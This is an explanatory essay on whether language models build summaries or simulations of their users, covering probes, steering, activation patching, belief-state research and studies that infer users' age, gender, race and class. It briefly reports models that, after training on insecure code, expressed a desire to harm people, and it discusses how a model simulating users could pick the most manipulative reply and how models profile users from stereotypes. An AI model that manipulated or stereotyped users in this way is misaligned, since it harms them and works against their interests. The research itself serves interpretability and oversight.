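# How Language Models Represent Their Users: Internal Simulation or Summary Prediction

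## How does a chatbot come to have a picture of its user?

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude is a program built around a large language model, a neural network that takes in text and computes which piece of text is likely to come next. Chatbots adapt to the people who write to them. A cardiologist and a schoolchild who ask the same question about heart disease tend to get different answers once the rest of the conversation reveals who they are. The model's internal state must therefore carry information about the user, and any such information is called the *user model*.

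A chatbot's user model might be a summary, a structured state, or a simulation. A summary is a handful of estimates (novice, worried, probably benign). A structured state keeps the person's beliefs and feelings separate from the facts, and a simulation generates the person's reaction to a possible reply. The difference matters for manipulation, because a system that could test replies on a simulated user could pick whichever one influences the real user most. It also matters for oversight, because an inspector needs to know whether to look for a few readable estimates or a running process.

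### A chat is one text

A language model receives a chat as a single string of text, although on screen it looks like two parties taking turns. Before each reply, the chatbot's software joins all the messages so far, including the model's own earlier answers, and adds markers to show whose turn is whose. *Chat templates*, a programmers' guide from Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models, describes a chat as "still just a sequence of tokens". Tokens are the units in which a model handles text, usually short words or fragments of longer ones.

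Developers choose different conventions for the markers. Hugging Face gives the example of two chat models trained from the same base model. One uses a pair of instruction tags around each user message, the other uses a role label before every message, and either would perform drastically worse with the other's markers. Most formats also include roles besides the user and the chatbot. A system message, usually at the start, contains instructions on how to behave, such as answering everything as a pirate in Hugging Face's sample. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026), on a recent model in Google's Gemma family, also describes a role for the output of tools, such as a search engine.

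The final marker in the string opens the assistant's turn. Hugging Face warns that without it, a model may continue the user's message instead of replying. The same network can therefore write both the user's lines and the assistant's, although in normal use the software only has it generate the assistant's.

### Two stages of training

Developers make such a model in two stages. In the first, *pretraining*, they use an enormous collection of documents, including books, news, computer code and forum threads, to adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it computes, so that it gets better at predicting each token from the ones before. Nobody has to label the writers by age or mood. What comes next in a text depends a good deal on who is writing it, so clues about the writer improve the prediction. For example, a forum post that opens with a misspelt question about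 a first mortgage will continue differently from one that opens with a swap rate.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, an essay from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, describe a story in which Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job without knowing that he wants it himself. They argue that continuing the story requires modelling what Linda and David believe and want, and that continuing a forum thread requires simulating the people in it. The first claim is more plausible than the second, because a model can predict much of the average forum reply from topic and tone alone.

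Pretraining produces a *base model*, which can already give a passable answer when a transcript stops at the assistant's turn, because an answer is the likely continuation. *Post-training* makes it do so reliably. Developers feed in dialogues between a user and an assistant and adjust the weights to improve the assistant's turns, with the user's turns serving as context. Marks and colleagues describe this as reinforcing helpful, accurate and thoughtful responses and weakening inaccurate or harmful ones. A user model could therefore develop in both stages, in pretraining because clues about a writer help to predict the writer's next words, and in post-training, presumably, because developers often prefer replies that suit the person asking.

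Neither stage of training gives the model information about particular users, except that the training documents may discuss public figures. The weights are the same for everybody and ordinarily stay fixed while people chat, so a new conversation starts with no information about the user unless the software adds some before the first message, such as a name and country from the account or notes from earlier chats.

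Many chatbots now keep such notes. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* gives the example of a person who once mentioned liking Thai food and later asks what to have for lunch; ChatGPT may take the earlier remark into account. Anthropic promises in *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* that Claude will start from what it already holds about the user, though by default it does not store sensitive subjects such as health or beliefs. OpenAI cautions that deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory that ChatGPT saved from it. When the model's weights are fixed, though, a remembered fact has to reach the model as input, just like a fact that the user typed a minute ago. The model computes its picture of the user afresh from that input in both cases.

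### One message on its way through the model

Suppose someone starts a chat by writing "The vet says Biscuit has a heart murmur. Is that bad?" The software adds the markers and cuts the string into perhaps twenty tokens. "Vet" probably stays whole, while "murmur" may be split in two. The model turns each token into a list of numbers, typically thousands of them, and passes these lists through a series of layers, often several dozen.

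Each layer adds to every list twice. The first addition comes from *attention heads*, units that move information between positions in the text. A head working at one token scores the tokens up to that point for relevance, turns the scores into shares that sum to one, and adds in a mixture of what those tokens carry, in proportion to the shares. A head at "Biscuit" might draw on "vet", so that a list which began as the list for something to eat comes to indicate an animal. The second addition comes from a small network that works on each position separately and does much of the recall of facts, such as the link between murmurs and faulty valves. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, write the step as a sum, which in simplified form is

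h(new) = h(old) + attention output + feed-forward output

where h is the list at one position and "feed-forward" refers to the small network. Since a layer adds to the list and does not replace it, information from an early layer can remain available to much later ones.

The lists at all the layers are the model's *activations*. They are specific to one text and change with every word of it. The model's weights are the same in every chat, so a user model, whatever form it takes, has to be in the activations.

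At the last position, where the assistant's turn opens, the model converts the final list of numbers into a probability for each token in its vocabulary. "A" might get 30 per cent (as in "A heart murmur isn't always serious"), "Not" 20 per cent and "I" 12 per cent, with many thousands of other tokens sharing the rest. The software picks one token and appends it to the text, and the model then computes probabilities for the next one.

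No step in this procedure is dedicated to working out who is writing, but the message contains clues. The writer mentions the vet as someone else, calls the animal by name, and asks "Is that bad?", which sounds like a worried owner. Suppose the same person then asks, "What does grade 3 mean?" Nothing in that question shows who is asking or even that a dog is involved, but the attention heads at the new tokens can draw on all the old ones. A sensible answer for this reader would explain that vets grade murmurs from one to six by loudness, and that the grade alone does not establish how ill Biscuit is. If the chat had opened with "Revising for my vet finals. Case: spaniel with a heart murmur", the same question should bring an answer about where to place the stethoscope and which scan to order.

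*LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) describes a method for translating activations into ordinary language that relies on information being carried forward from earlier text. The researchers place an instruction, such as to play some character, before a question, and sometimes withhold the instruction's activations from the network that does the translating. The network can still do the task because, through attention, the activations on the question retain information about the instruction. In the same way, a user's early remark can affect the activations on later text.

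The tailored answer alone does not show how the model produced it. The model may have computed something like "this person has no veterinary training" and written accordingly. Or it may have computed nothing of the sort, and the chatty wording of the first message made chatty wording more probable in the reply. Biscuit's owner would get the same reply either way, so researchers have to examine the model's internal computations to tell which happened.

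### Reading and changing activations

A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property from a model's activations. They run the model over many texts for which they know the right label, save the activations at some layer, and fit the classifier to predict the label from them. For example, in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) added the words "I think the age of this user is" to the end of conversations and trained probes on the activations at the last token to distinguish children, adolescents, adults and older adults. Their probes are linear, as most are. A linear probe multiplies each activation value by a coefficient, adds up the products and converts the total into a probability. The coefficients define a direction in the space of possible activations. For a probe that detects children, the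 further the activations lie in that direction, the higher the probability it gives that the user is a child.

If the probe does well on texts it was not trained on, the information is present in the activations, at least in the sense that it can be extracted. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a critical review of the method, explains why even this conclusion needs care. Researchers train the probe separately from the model, and a good score may reflect the probe more than the model. A complex classifier can memorise its examples or infer the property from partial clues. One check is to retrain the probe on randomly shuffled labels. If it scores almost as well on these as on the real ones, the original result shows very little, so the gap between the two scores, called *selectivity*, is a better guide than the first score alone. Belinkov adds that this check suits properties of single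 words and is harder to extend to whole sentences, which is a problem here because a user's age or mood is a property of an entire conversation. The wording alone may also reveal such traits, so a probe has to beat a *text-only floor*, the score of a classifier that has no access to the activations.

The larger gap is between the information present in a model's activations and the information the model uses. Suppose Biscuit's owner uses the spelling "colour". A probe might detect from the activations that the writer is probably British, but that fact might have no influence on what the model writes about heart murmurs. Activations contain some information from earlier processing that no later layer depends on. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend using probes to generate hypotheses, and they caution that a probe finding information doesn't show that the model relies on it. They add that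 a low score doesn't show that the information is absent, because it may be in a form too complex for a simple probe to detect.

Showing use takes an intervention. In *steering*, researchers change the activations while the model runs and check whether its behaviour changes as they predicted. They first need a direction, which can come from a probe's coefficients or from averages: take the mean activations over chats with veterinary students, subtract the mean over chats with pet owners, and call the difference v. Then, while the model processes the chat about Biscuit, they replace the activations h at some layer with

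h + αv

where the number α sets the strength of the push. If the explanation of grade 3 turns technical although no word of the chat has changed, then v affects what the model writes. Chen and colleagues apply the same operation to user traits, adding a multiple of a probe's vector to make the model answer as it would for, say, an older person.

The vector v might represent "the user has veterinary training" or only "write in a technical style", and a more technical paragraph about murmurs is consistent with both. A sharper test would be to steer with v and then ask a question whose answer should depend on which reading is right, such as what the user probably does for a living. Barez and colleagues caution that an added vector can shift several features at once or produce the desired behaviour through a pathway that the model does not normally use, and that a direction derived from one set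 of texts may fail on another.

Researchers can also remove information using *amnesic probing*. They use a probe to find the direction that carries a property, delete the part of the activations that lies along it, and let the model continue. If the output changes, that is evidence that the model was using the property, provided the deletion did not remove other information too. Unchanged output is only weak evidence that the model wasn't using the property, because it may hold a second copy elsewhere.

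The third tool, *activation patching*, copies activations from one run into another. An experimenter could run the model on the owner's chat and on the student's chat, both ending in "What does grade 3 mean?", and save the student's activations. Then comes a second run on the owner's chat, in which the experimenter overwrites the activations at one layer and one token with the saved ones and lets everything else proceed as usual. Barez and colleagues define the effect as

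effect = M(original run) − M(patched run)

where M is any score computed from the output, for example how much more probable the model makes a plain opening word than a technical one. A large effect means that the copied numbers carried something on which the answer depends. Repeating the swap layer by layer and token by token yields a map of where in the model, and at which point in the conversation, that something sits.

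One advantage of patching over steering is that the substituted numbers come from a real run of the same model, so the experimenter does not have to guess a direction or strength. But the owner's chat and the student's chat differ in worry, phrasing and whether the dog has a name, as well as in expertise, and a patch may carry over all of these differences. A better pair of texts would be identical except that one says "I'm a vet" and the other says "I'm a baker". Even a clear result from such a pair would not show what form the information takes, because the patch would affect both a stored estimate that the user trained as a vet and a process that worked out how a vet would react to each possible reply.

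## What would count as simulating a user, and does predicting text require it?

An experimenter who could read every activation while a chatbot prepared its answer to Biscuit's owner would still have to decide what to look for. A *summary* contains estimates such as "probably no veterinary training" and "probably worried", but no forecast of how the owner would react to different replies. A *structured state* would also record who believes what, which a summary might reduce to "worried". For example, the owner may believe that Biscuit is dying while the vet believes that the murmur is harmless, and both may be wrong.

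A *simulation* computes how the user would react to a possible reply, starting from a representation of the user's state. A summary of the user can serve as that representation, so finding one in a model does not rule out simulation.

### A worked example

Suppose that before the user writes anything, a model gives even odds that the user is a novice or an expert. The user then asks a question that a novice would ask with probability 0.4 and an expert with probability 0.05. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence, gives

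P(novice | question) = (0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.05) ≈ 0.89

The 0.89 is a summary. Now suppose there are two possible replies. One is full of jargon and confuses 60 per cent of novices and 10 per cent of experts. The other is plain and confuses 20 per cent of novices and 10 per cent of experts. The forecasts are

jargon: 0.89 × 0.6 + 0.11 × 0.1 ≈ 0.54

plain: 0.89 × 0.2 + 0.11 × 0.1 ≈ 0.19

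Comparing these two forecasts is about the simplest process that counts as a simulation. It uses only one number about the user and four about how people react, not an imagined person with a voice and a history.

A cruder program that forecasts nothing and follows the rule "if the user is probably a novice, write plainly" would also choose the plain reply. Telling the two programs apart requires changing how the user would react without changing the summary. Suppose the user is going through the vet's written report term by term, so that a reply without the technical terms would confuse 70 per cent of novices. The user is as likely to be a novice as before, so the rule still produces the plain reply. But the forecast chance that this reply will confuse the user has risen to 0.63, so the simulation switches to jargon. A programmer could add a rule for written reports, and more rules for other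 exceptions. With enough rules, the two programs would differ only on unfamiliar cases.

### What a perfect predictor has to keep

Statisticians call a quantity a *sufficient statistic* if it preserves everything in the data that is relevant to a prediction. To predict the next toss of a coin of unknown bias, the numbers of heads and tails so far are sufficient, and their order doesn't matter. The 0.89 probability that the user is a novice is sufficient as long as the user's reactions depend only on whether they are a novice. If reactions also depend on how worried the user is, a good predictor has to keep information about that too.

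The same idea applies to things that change over time. A *hidden Markov model* is an imaginary machine that moves between unseen states and emits a symbol at each move. Someone who knows the machine's rules but sees only the symbols can do no better than keep a probability for each hidden state. This set of probabilities is the *belief state*, and it is a sufficient statistic for everything the machine will emit. After each symbol x the observer revises it:

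new P(state j) = Σᵢ old P(state i) × P(emit x and move to j | i) / P(x)

The novice example is a simple case in which the user's hidden state doesn't change. If the chatbot sends the jargon reply and the user is confused, the probability that the user is a novice rises from 0.89 to 0.98. If the user follows it easily, the probability falls to 0.78. The formula also covers cases where the state changes, such as when the user learns something from the reply.

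Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, argue that language models should keep more than the odds for the next token, even though they are trained to predict one token at a time. They illustrate this with a machine that endlessly repeats a 0, a 1 and a random digit (0 or 1). An observer who joins partway through and sees "01" knows that the random digit comes next, while one who sees "10" cannot tell whether a 0 or a 1 is due. Both should give even odds on the next digit. But after "01" the digit after next is certain to be 0, whereas after "10" it is 0 only a quarter of the time. A predictor that kept only its next-digit odds would lose that difference and predict the following digit less accurately.

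The researchers trained small transformers, the type of network behind chatbots, on the output of such machines. In one test, many of the 36 belief states implied the same odds for the next symbol. Distances between the network's internal representations closely matched the distances between belief states (an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) but poorly matched the distances between next-symbol odds (0.31). The close match appeared only when the researchers pooled all the layers. Their machines had three to five hidden states, and they did not test whether the networks carry out the updating in the formula. They suggest that if the idea were extended to users, a model would have to infer from the conversation both what kind of user it has and that user's current state.

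Later work found belief states in full-sized language models. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six openly available models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden machines, most of them newly invented. Linear probes recovered the belief states with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99. Replacing one belief state with another moved the models' predictions towards those the new state implied.

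A user has many properties, and tracking every combination of them would take many dimensions. For example, five independent hidden factors with three states each have 243 combinations, so tracking them jointly takes 242 dimensions, while tracking each factor separately takes only 10 in total. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on data with five such factors and found that the activations came to occupy about 10 dimensions. Early in training, the networks tended to represent the factors separately even on data where this made their predictions worse.

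Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, did something similar with interacting agents, simple programs that each respond to the other's output. The trained network kept a separate belief state for each agent, and replacing one of these states shifted the predictions about 98 per cent of the way to those expected for the new state. The network's state appears structured, but it consists of estimates of each agent's hidden memory, and nothing in the experiment required it to record an agent's false beliefs. The separation also depended on seeing everything the agents did. For another such pair, hiding one agent's actions increased the number of dimensions an ideal predictor needed from 8 to about 22. A chatbot sees only what its user types, so it misses much of what changes the user's mind.

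### From predicting text to modelling people

Hidden machines stand in for whatever produces real text, which is mostly people. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) claims that a language model predicting the next word sometimes infers a partial representation of the beliefs, desires and intentions of the text's author, or of people the text mentions. It also claims that this representation then influences what the model writes, much as an author's state of mind influences what the author writes.

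Andreas invented an encyclopedia with three types of author. One type believes a list A of propositions, another believes a list B, and the third believes both lists, even where they contradict each other. He trained a small network on 10,000 unsigned articles. Because the encyclopedia contradicts itself, the network could not predict it from a single set of facts and had to infer which type of author had written each article. A linear probe on the activations at the fifth token identified the type with 98 per cent accuracy. When Andreas started the network from the average activations for A-type articles, it generated A-type propositions 89 per cent of the time.

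This is good evidence that a network can infer a summary of an author and use it. But the task only requires a label with three values, and Andreas concedes that the findings from real language models concern "narrow slices" of belief and desire. He also notes that planning programs search through possibilities for as long as they need, while a network with a fixed number of layers does a fixed amount of computation per token. A model can do more computation by writing out intermediate steps, as many current chatbots do before they reply. A simulation of the user could therefore take place partly in this written reasoning, where a reader might find it without a probe.

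A broader view compares the trained network to a law of physics. The same law can describe the motion of a planet or a falling stone, depending on the starting conditions. Similarly, the same network can continue a villain's speech or a quarrel between neighbours, depending on the opening text. On this view, the network is a *simulator* that runs the simulation one token at a time. The view's supporters call the characters it writes *simulacra* and treat them as distinct from the network.

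In this sense a chatbot can simulate its user, well or badly, if the software lets it continue past its own reply and write the user's next message. The simulator view describes what the network would write in that case, not whether it works out the user's reaction internally before replying.

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023), by Murray Shanahan and colleagues, compares a chatbot's role to the secret object in a game of 20 questions. A chatbot playing the game need not choose an object at the start. It can keep a range of objects open, and each answer rules some out. According to the paper, a chatbot keeps a range of possible characters open for itself in the same way, but the paper does not claim that these characters are explicitly represented inside the system. Similarly, saying that a chatbot keeps several possible users open does not imply that it explicitly represents each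 one.

Marks and colleagues apply this line of thought to finished chatbots in their *persona selection model*. On their account, pretraining teaches the network to simulate many characters, or *personas*, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Part of their evidence is that training can change behavior it didn't target. For example, models that researchers had trained to write insecure code went on to express a desire to harm people. This makes more sense if training on sabotaged code raises the probability that the Assistant is the kind of character who sabotages things than if it teaches an isolated habit. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete the account is, and the alternatives they describe range from a neutral engine with no aims of its own to an alien agent that wears the Assistant as a mask.

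The persona selection model is about the Assistant, but if a network represents characters in general, it could represent the user the same way. One of the essay's experiments suggests that the model's version of the user would not be neutral. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue an unfinished user message in which a coin toss would decide between a dice problem and a request for help with poisoning a city's water. It wrote that the coin landed on the dice problem 88 per cent of the time and on the poisoning 1 per cent. Over many variants of this test, the pretrained model it was built from typically gave about even odds. Post-training was aimed at the assistant's turns, but it also changed what the model wrote for the user.

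Suppose the training data includes a forum thread with a question, an answer and the questioner's response. To predict the response well, a network has to combine what it has inferred about the questioner with the answer they received. This means forecasting a reaction, so prediction does favour the ingredients of a simulation. But the network needs the forecast only once the answer is in the text, and predicting the response never requires it to work out how the questioner would have reacted to a different answer.

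Anticipating a reader's reaction could help the network predict an answer, since people who write answers often think about their readers. But the network could also learn what considerate answers look like without anticipating reactions. Post-training changes the objective, because developers reward replies that people like. Comparing users' likely reactions to possible replies would help the network earn that reward, and so would learning many rules like "write plainly for novices".

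### How far cheap regularities go

The argument from perfect prediction applies only loosely to real models, which are imperfect and may find a shortcut that predicts nearly as well. To measure how well a shortcut would predict their letter sequences, Balcells and colleagues compared one of their models, Qwen3.5-9B, with predictors that look only at the last few letters. The model was typically as accurate as a predictor with a memory of three to five letters, and in the best case eleven. They accept that such a predictor could match the model's accuracy without any belief state, so their case rests on the probes and interventions. They also leave unresolved whether the information in the belief state beyond the odds for the next letter influences later predictions. A forecast of a user's reaction would depend on that kind of information.

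*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) ran the test on text closer to ordinary language. Jerpelea steered a model as it wrote, at each token, in one of eight directions arranged in a ring. The direction usually stayed the same for about 20 tokens and then switched to a neighbour on the ring. A small network trained on this text tracked the hidden direction with an R² of 0.49. A second network was trained on similar text in which the direction jumped at random, so it could not learn the ring, but it still scored 0.41 on the same documents as the first. The two networks did equally well up to the first switch in each document.

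Most of the score came from recognising the current direction by its effect on the words, and knowing how directions follow one another added only 0.08. With users, the similar distinction is between recognising that a person is worried and predicting how a blunt reply would affect the worry. Recognising the worry is enough for a summary, but a simulation must also predict the reply's effect. Jerpelea's result suggests that a network can get most of the score by recognising the current state, without knowing much about how states change, at least when the words give steady evidence.

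Fluent text doesn't even require a consistent author. Andreas quotes a passage by OpenAI's GPT-3 in which the narrator says they never ate grilled cheese before their mother died, but also that their mother always made it for them when they were a child. Each sentence follows naturally from the one before, but they can't all be true of one person. Current models rarely contradict themselves so obviously. They may represent authors better or use better shortcuts, and we can't tell which from the text alone.

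### Simulation theory and theory-theory

Philosophers of mind have argued since the 1980s over how people infer what others think and feel. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) describes the two main positions. According to *simulation theory*, we use our own minds to model other people's. To guess a chess opponent's next move, I imagine having her position and aims, decide what I would do, and attribute that decision to her. According to *theory-theory*, we apply learned generalisations about what people do when they believe or want certain things.

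"Simulation" has a narrower meaning in this debate than in the definition above. The philosopher Susan Hurley argued that a process counts as simulation only if it reuses the mechanism that produces the same kind of state in oneself. The encyclopedia's example is Rosanna, a brilliant reasoner who forms a mental image of a banana entirely from her detailed knowledge of how vision works. She gets the right image, but Hurley would call the process theorising because it does not reuse her visual system. By the same standard, a chatbot that multiplied 0.89 by stored rates of confusion would be applying a theory of users. It would still have forecast a reaction to a reply, which is what matters for manipulation.

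If simulation theory describes how a chatbot predicts its user, the components that determine how the Assistant responds to news should also be active when the model predicts the user's response, and disabling them should impair both. The model's mistakes should be biased towards the Assistant's own knowledge and preferences. For example, it would overestimate how much jargon a novice can follow. If the model relies on generalisations instead, an experimenter should be able to change what it predicts about novices without affecting the Assistant's own grasp of jargon, and its mistakes should mostly involve unusual people whom the generalisations don't fit. The Assistant's preferences seem to have influenced the user's part in the coin-toss result, but this is weak evidence for simulation theory because a coin has no mind to simulate.

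Shared components don't establish simulation either. The philosopher Alvin Goldman objected to Hurley that a person who pictures the Golden Gate Bridge while someone else looks at a banana reuses the visual system but doesn't simulate what the other person sees. To count as simulation, the reused mechanism has to produce a state that resembles the other person's. This objection applies more strongly to a language model, because it uses the same layers for everything it writes.

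Many philosophers now think we understand other people through a mixture of rules and simulation. If I know that Little Jimmy is happy whenever he finds a dollar, and that he has just found one, I don't need to imagine anything to conclude that he is happy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that people readily spot exceptions to such rules, arguably by putting themselves in Jimmy's place. A chatbot could similarly apply rules to ordinary users and use something closer to simulation for odd cases.

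### Five tests

A model could pass the first two tests below with only a summary of the user. The third tests for a structured state. The fourth applies to any user model that is supposed to last through a conversation, and the fifth tests for a simulation.

1. The activations carry information beyond the wording. A probe that scores above the text-only floor suggests that the model has worked out something about the user that is not plain from the words.

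2. The model uses the information. Steering the estimate that Biscuit's owner is a novice should change more than the style of the reply.

3. Beliefs stay apart from facts and attached to the right person. If the owner thinks that grade 3 means three months to live, the model should be able to predict what the owner will do on that belief, still give the correct meaning of grade 3, and not attribute the mistake to the vet.

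4. The user model persists and updates. It should survive several turns about something else, such as dog food, and then shift when new evidence arrives. In the worked example, confusion after the jargon reply should raise the estimate from 0.89 to 0.98. A model that merely reacts to the latest message would fail the first half of this test, and one that never revises its first impression would fail the second.

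5. Forecasts depend on the reply. In the worked example, switching from jargon to plain language lowers a novice's risk of confusion by 40 percentage points and an expert's by none. A model that forecasts "this user is easily confused" whatever the reply has only a summary. The forecast has to vary with the user and the reply together. Asking a model to predict the user's next message after a given reply tests whether it can make such forecasts. To show that it makes them in ordinary use, researchers would have to find the forecasts in its activations or its written reasoning before it replies, and show that altering them changes which reply it gives.

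## Can a user's traits be read from a model's activations?

Language models can guess a lot about people from what they write. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab et al., 2023) gives the example of a commuter who complains online about always getting stuck at an intersection "waiting for a hook turn". GPT-4 inferred that the writer was from Melbourne, because the hook turn is a driving manoeuvre used mainly there.

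The researchers hand-labelled 520 public Reddit profiles for eight attributes, including age, income and place of birth. Where they were fairly sure of the label, GPT-4's first guess matched it 85.5 per cent of the time, ranging from 62.5 per cent for income to 97.8 per cent for sex. They then ran the comments through a commercial anonymising tool that removes details such as place names, ages and dates. GPT-4 still got about 55 per cent of the locations right, down from 86 per cent. Because the labels are the researchers' judgements, the scores measure agreement with careful human readers, and a guess based on a stereotype those readers shared with the model would count as correct.

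Dating profiles avoid that problem because people fill in their own details. *Language Models Model Us* (2024) tested GPT-3.5 on about 300 words from each profile. The model was right about gender 86 per cent of the time, ethnicity 82 per cent and college education 79 per cent. Always choosing the most common answer would have scored about 50, 60 and 56 per cent. In a separate check, dropping every profile that contained a gendered word lowered accuracy on gender only from 90 to 88 per cent. On sexual orientation, though, GPT-3.5 scored 67 per cent, while always answering "straight" would have scored 93 per cent.

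More recent work uses chats. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) reports that a model's first guess was right for 76.5 per cent of the 2,166 attributes it inferred from 240 synthetic conversations. Traits seem to be harder to infer from real chats. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) obtained the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 consenting people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed messages in which people stated details such as their age, gender or religion, then asked Llama-3.3-70B to infer three traits from the rest. Its F1 scores (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms) were 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age bracket.

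A standard classifier using only simple features of the same histories scored 0.52, 0.64 and 0.48. The language model therefore did much better than the classifier on country, somewhat better on gender and barely better on age. Many of its mistakes followed stereotypes. It classed 165 of the 360 women as men, often citing their technical questions. It also placed none of the 59 people aged 45 or over in the right age bracket.

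In all these experiments, researchers asked a model to profile a writer. A chatbot helping with a recipe gets no such request and may never compute anything about the cook's age. To find out whether it does, researchers have to examine its activations.

### The TalkTuner study

The best-known attempt is TalkTuner, a chatbot with a dashboard that displays what its activations indicate about the user. Chen and colleagues built it on the open model Llama-2-Chat-13B. They needed chats with known users to train probes, but few real chats come with the user's details, so they had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat play users of a given age, gender, education or socioeconomic status. This produced between 2,900 and 4,500 conversations for each trait. They had planned to include non-binary users but dropped the category because the generated chats confused gender identity with sexual orientation. To check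 the labels, they asked GPT-4 to identify the traits from the finished chats. Its answers matched the intended label 88 per cent of the time for age, 93 per cent for gender and 95 per cent for socioeconomic status.

The researchers trained two kinds of linear probe. A *reading probe*, described earlier, is for chats that end with the added words "I think the age of this user is" (or gender, and so on). A *control probe* uses the activations at the end of the user's message, just before the model replies. On chats not used in training, the reading probes were right 94 to 98 per cent of the time and the control probes 91 to 96 per cent. Chance was 25 to 50 per cent, depending on the trait.

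The added words more or less prompt the model to guess, so a reading probe might detect an estimate that the model would not otherwise have made. The control probes do not have this problem and scored nearly as well, which makes their results more informative.

The team also used directions from the control probes to steer the model, which changed how it answered the same request. Their 2025 follow-up, *What Kind of User Are You?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues), reported a larger test on several open models. Over 120 requests, steering had the same effect on the answers as describing the user in the prompt. As the researchers gradually raised the user's apparent socioeconomic status, the model suggested increasingly expensive purchases.

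The dashboard showed the probes' readings live beside the chat. Users could correct a reading, which steered the model towards the corrected value. Nineteen people tried it. Averaged over the traits, the readings were right about 55 per cent of the time at first and 78 per cent after six turns. They were right more often for men (70.4 per cent) than for women (58.6 per cent). Participants liked seeing the readings, which helped some notice biased answers and gave them a greater sense of control.

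Nineteen people are too few for a precise estimate, and they may have changed how they wrote because they could see the readings. Still, 78 per cent is well below the scores on synthetic chats. This may be because a language model playing a retired schoolteacher tends to mention retirement and teaching, which a real one asking for help with a printer may not.

### Traits from names, jobs and hobbies

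Synthetic users cause a second problem. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) point out in *Reading Between the Prompts* that the models playing TalkTuner's users conveyed traits mostly through stereotypes. A probe trained on these chats learns the stereotypes along with the trait, so we can't tell how much the chatbot itself relies on them. The remedy is to train the probe only on users who state a trait explicitly, then apply it to users who only hint at it.

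Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, probed the activations of four open models: Magistral 24B from France, Qwen3 14B from China, and GPT-OSS 20B and OLMo2-1B from the United States. They wrote 2,500 messages in which a user states their gender, race and class, each limited to two values. Every message also describes someone else with different traits, as in "I'm poor, my neighbor is rich", so the probe has to learn which traits belong to the user. They translated a quarter of the messages into ten other languages.

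The probes had an AUC above 0.98 on the three larger models and above 0.92 on OLMo. For gender, AUC is the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen woman as more likely to be female than a randomly chosen man, so random guessing would score 0.5. The high scores are not surprising, since the users had just said who they were.

The researchers then gave the models new messages that contained only a hint.

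- **Names.** In Magistral, the probes matched first names to the gender that usually bears them in the US census with an AUC of 0.989, and surnames to race with 0.984.
- **Jobs.** For 50 occupations, the gender that the probes indicated followed the actual share of women in the job, with rank correlations from 0.785 to 0.866 in the larger models. The match between indicated class and wages was looser, from 0.396 to 0.701.
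- **Tastes.** An earlier survey had asked Americans to place sports, foods, vehicles and other items on scales such as masculine to feminine. GPT-OSS's activations put about 80 per cent of pairs in the same order as the respondents for gender and race, and 68 per cent for class.

OLMo's developers publish its training data, so Bouchaud and Ramaciotti could look for the source of these associations. They sampled passages about people in various jobs and counted how many were women. The more often women appeared in passages about a job, the more female the probe's reading was for a user with that job (a correlation of 0.795).

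Steering gave further evidence. When asked to guess whether the user's parents came from France or Nigeria, a model switched answers as the researchers pushed its activations along the race direction. The gender direction similarly affected whether it guessed that the user's name was Luna or Max, and the class direction affected whether it placed them in Manhattan or the South Bronx.

The study also tested career advice. GPT-5 declined more than 98 per cent of requests to choose between two jobs for the user "as a man" or "as a woman". When the user instead had a stored memory of playing a sport that the probes linked to men, it chose the stereotypically male job 82.7 per cent of the time. For sports linked to women, the paper gives 62.5 per cent, but its text describes this as the share of stereotypically male jobs, while its figure describes it as the share of stereotypical choices, which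 would be female jobs. The researchers had no access to GPT-5's activations, so they could not check directly whether it represented the user's gender. If people who write about rugby also tend to write about engineering, a model could recommend engineering to a rugby player without representing the player's gender.

### When interests outweigh what the user said

Neplenbroek and colleagues tested what happens when hints about a user's traits conflict with what the user states. They generated 14,000 chats from templates with Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. Each chat starts with an introduction that may mention the user's age, gender, race or socioeconomic status. Six rounds of small requests follow, about foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits. Some chats use neutral topics, such as bread or watching movies, and others use topics that fit a stereotype, such as miso soup for Asian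 users or beer for men.

The researchers trained the probes only on the introductions, with "no information" as one of the possible labels. They also tested the model without a probe, by inserting "I think the race of this user is" and checking which group the model ranked as the most likely next word.

When the user stated a trait and then talked about neutral things, the models mostly retained it. Probe accuracy stayed above 90 per cent in Llama until the end of the chat, though in OLMo it fell to 67 per cent for age. When the user stated no trait, stereotyped interests often changed the probe's reading. After six rounds about stereotypically Asian interests, the probe classed Gemma's user as Asian in 98.8 per cent of chats, compared with 7.4 per cent after neutral ones. In Llama the figure rose from zero to 24.6 per cent.

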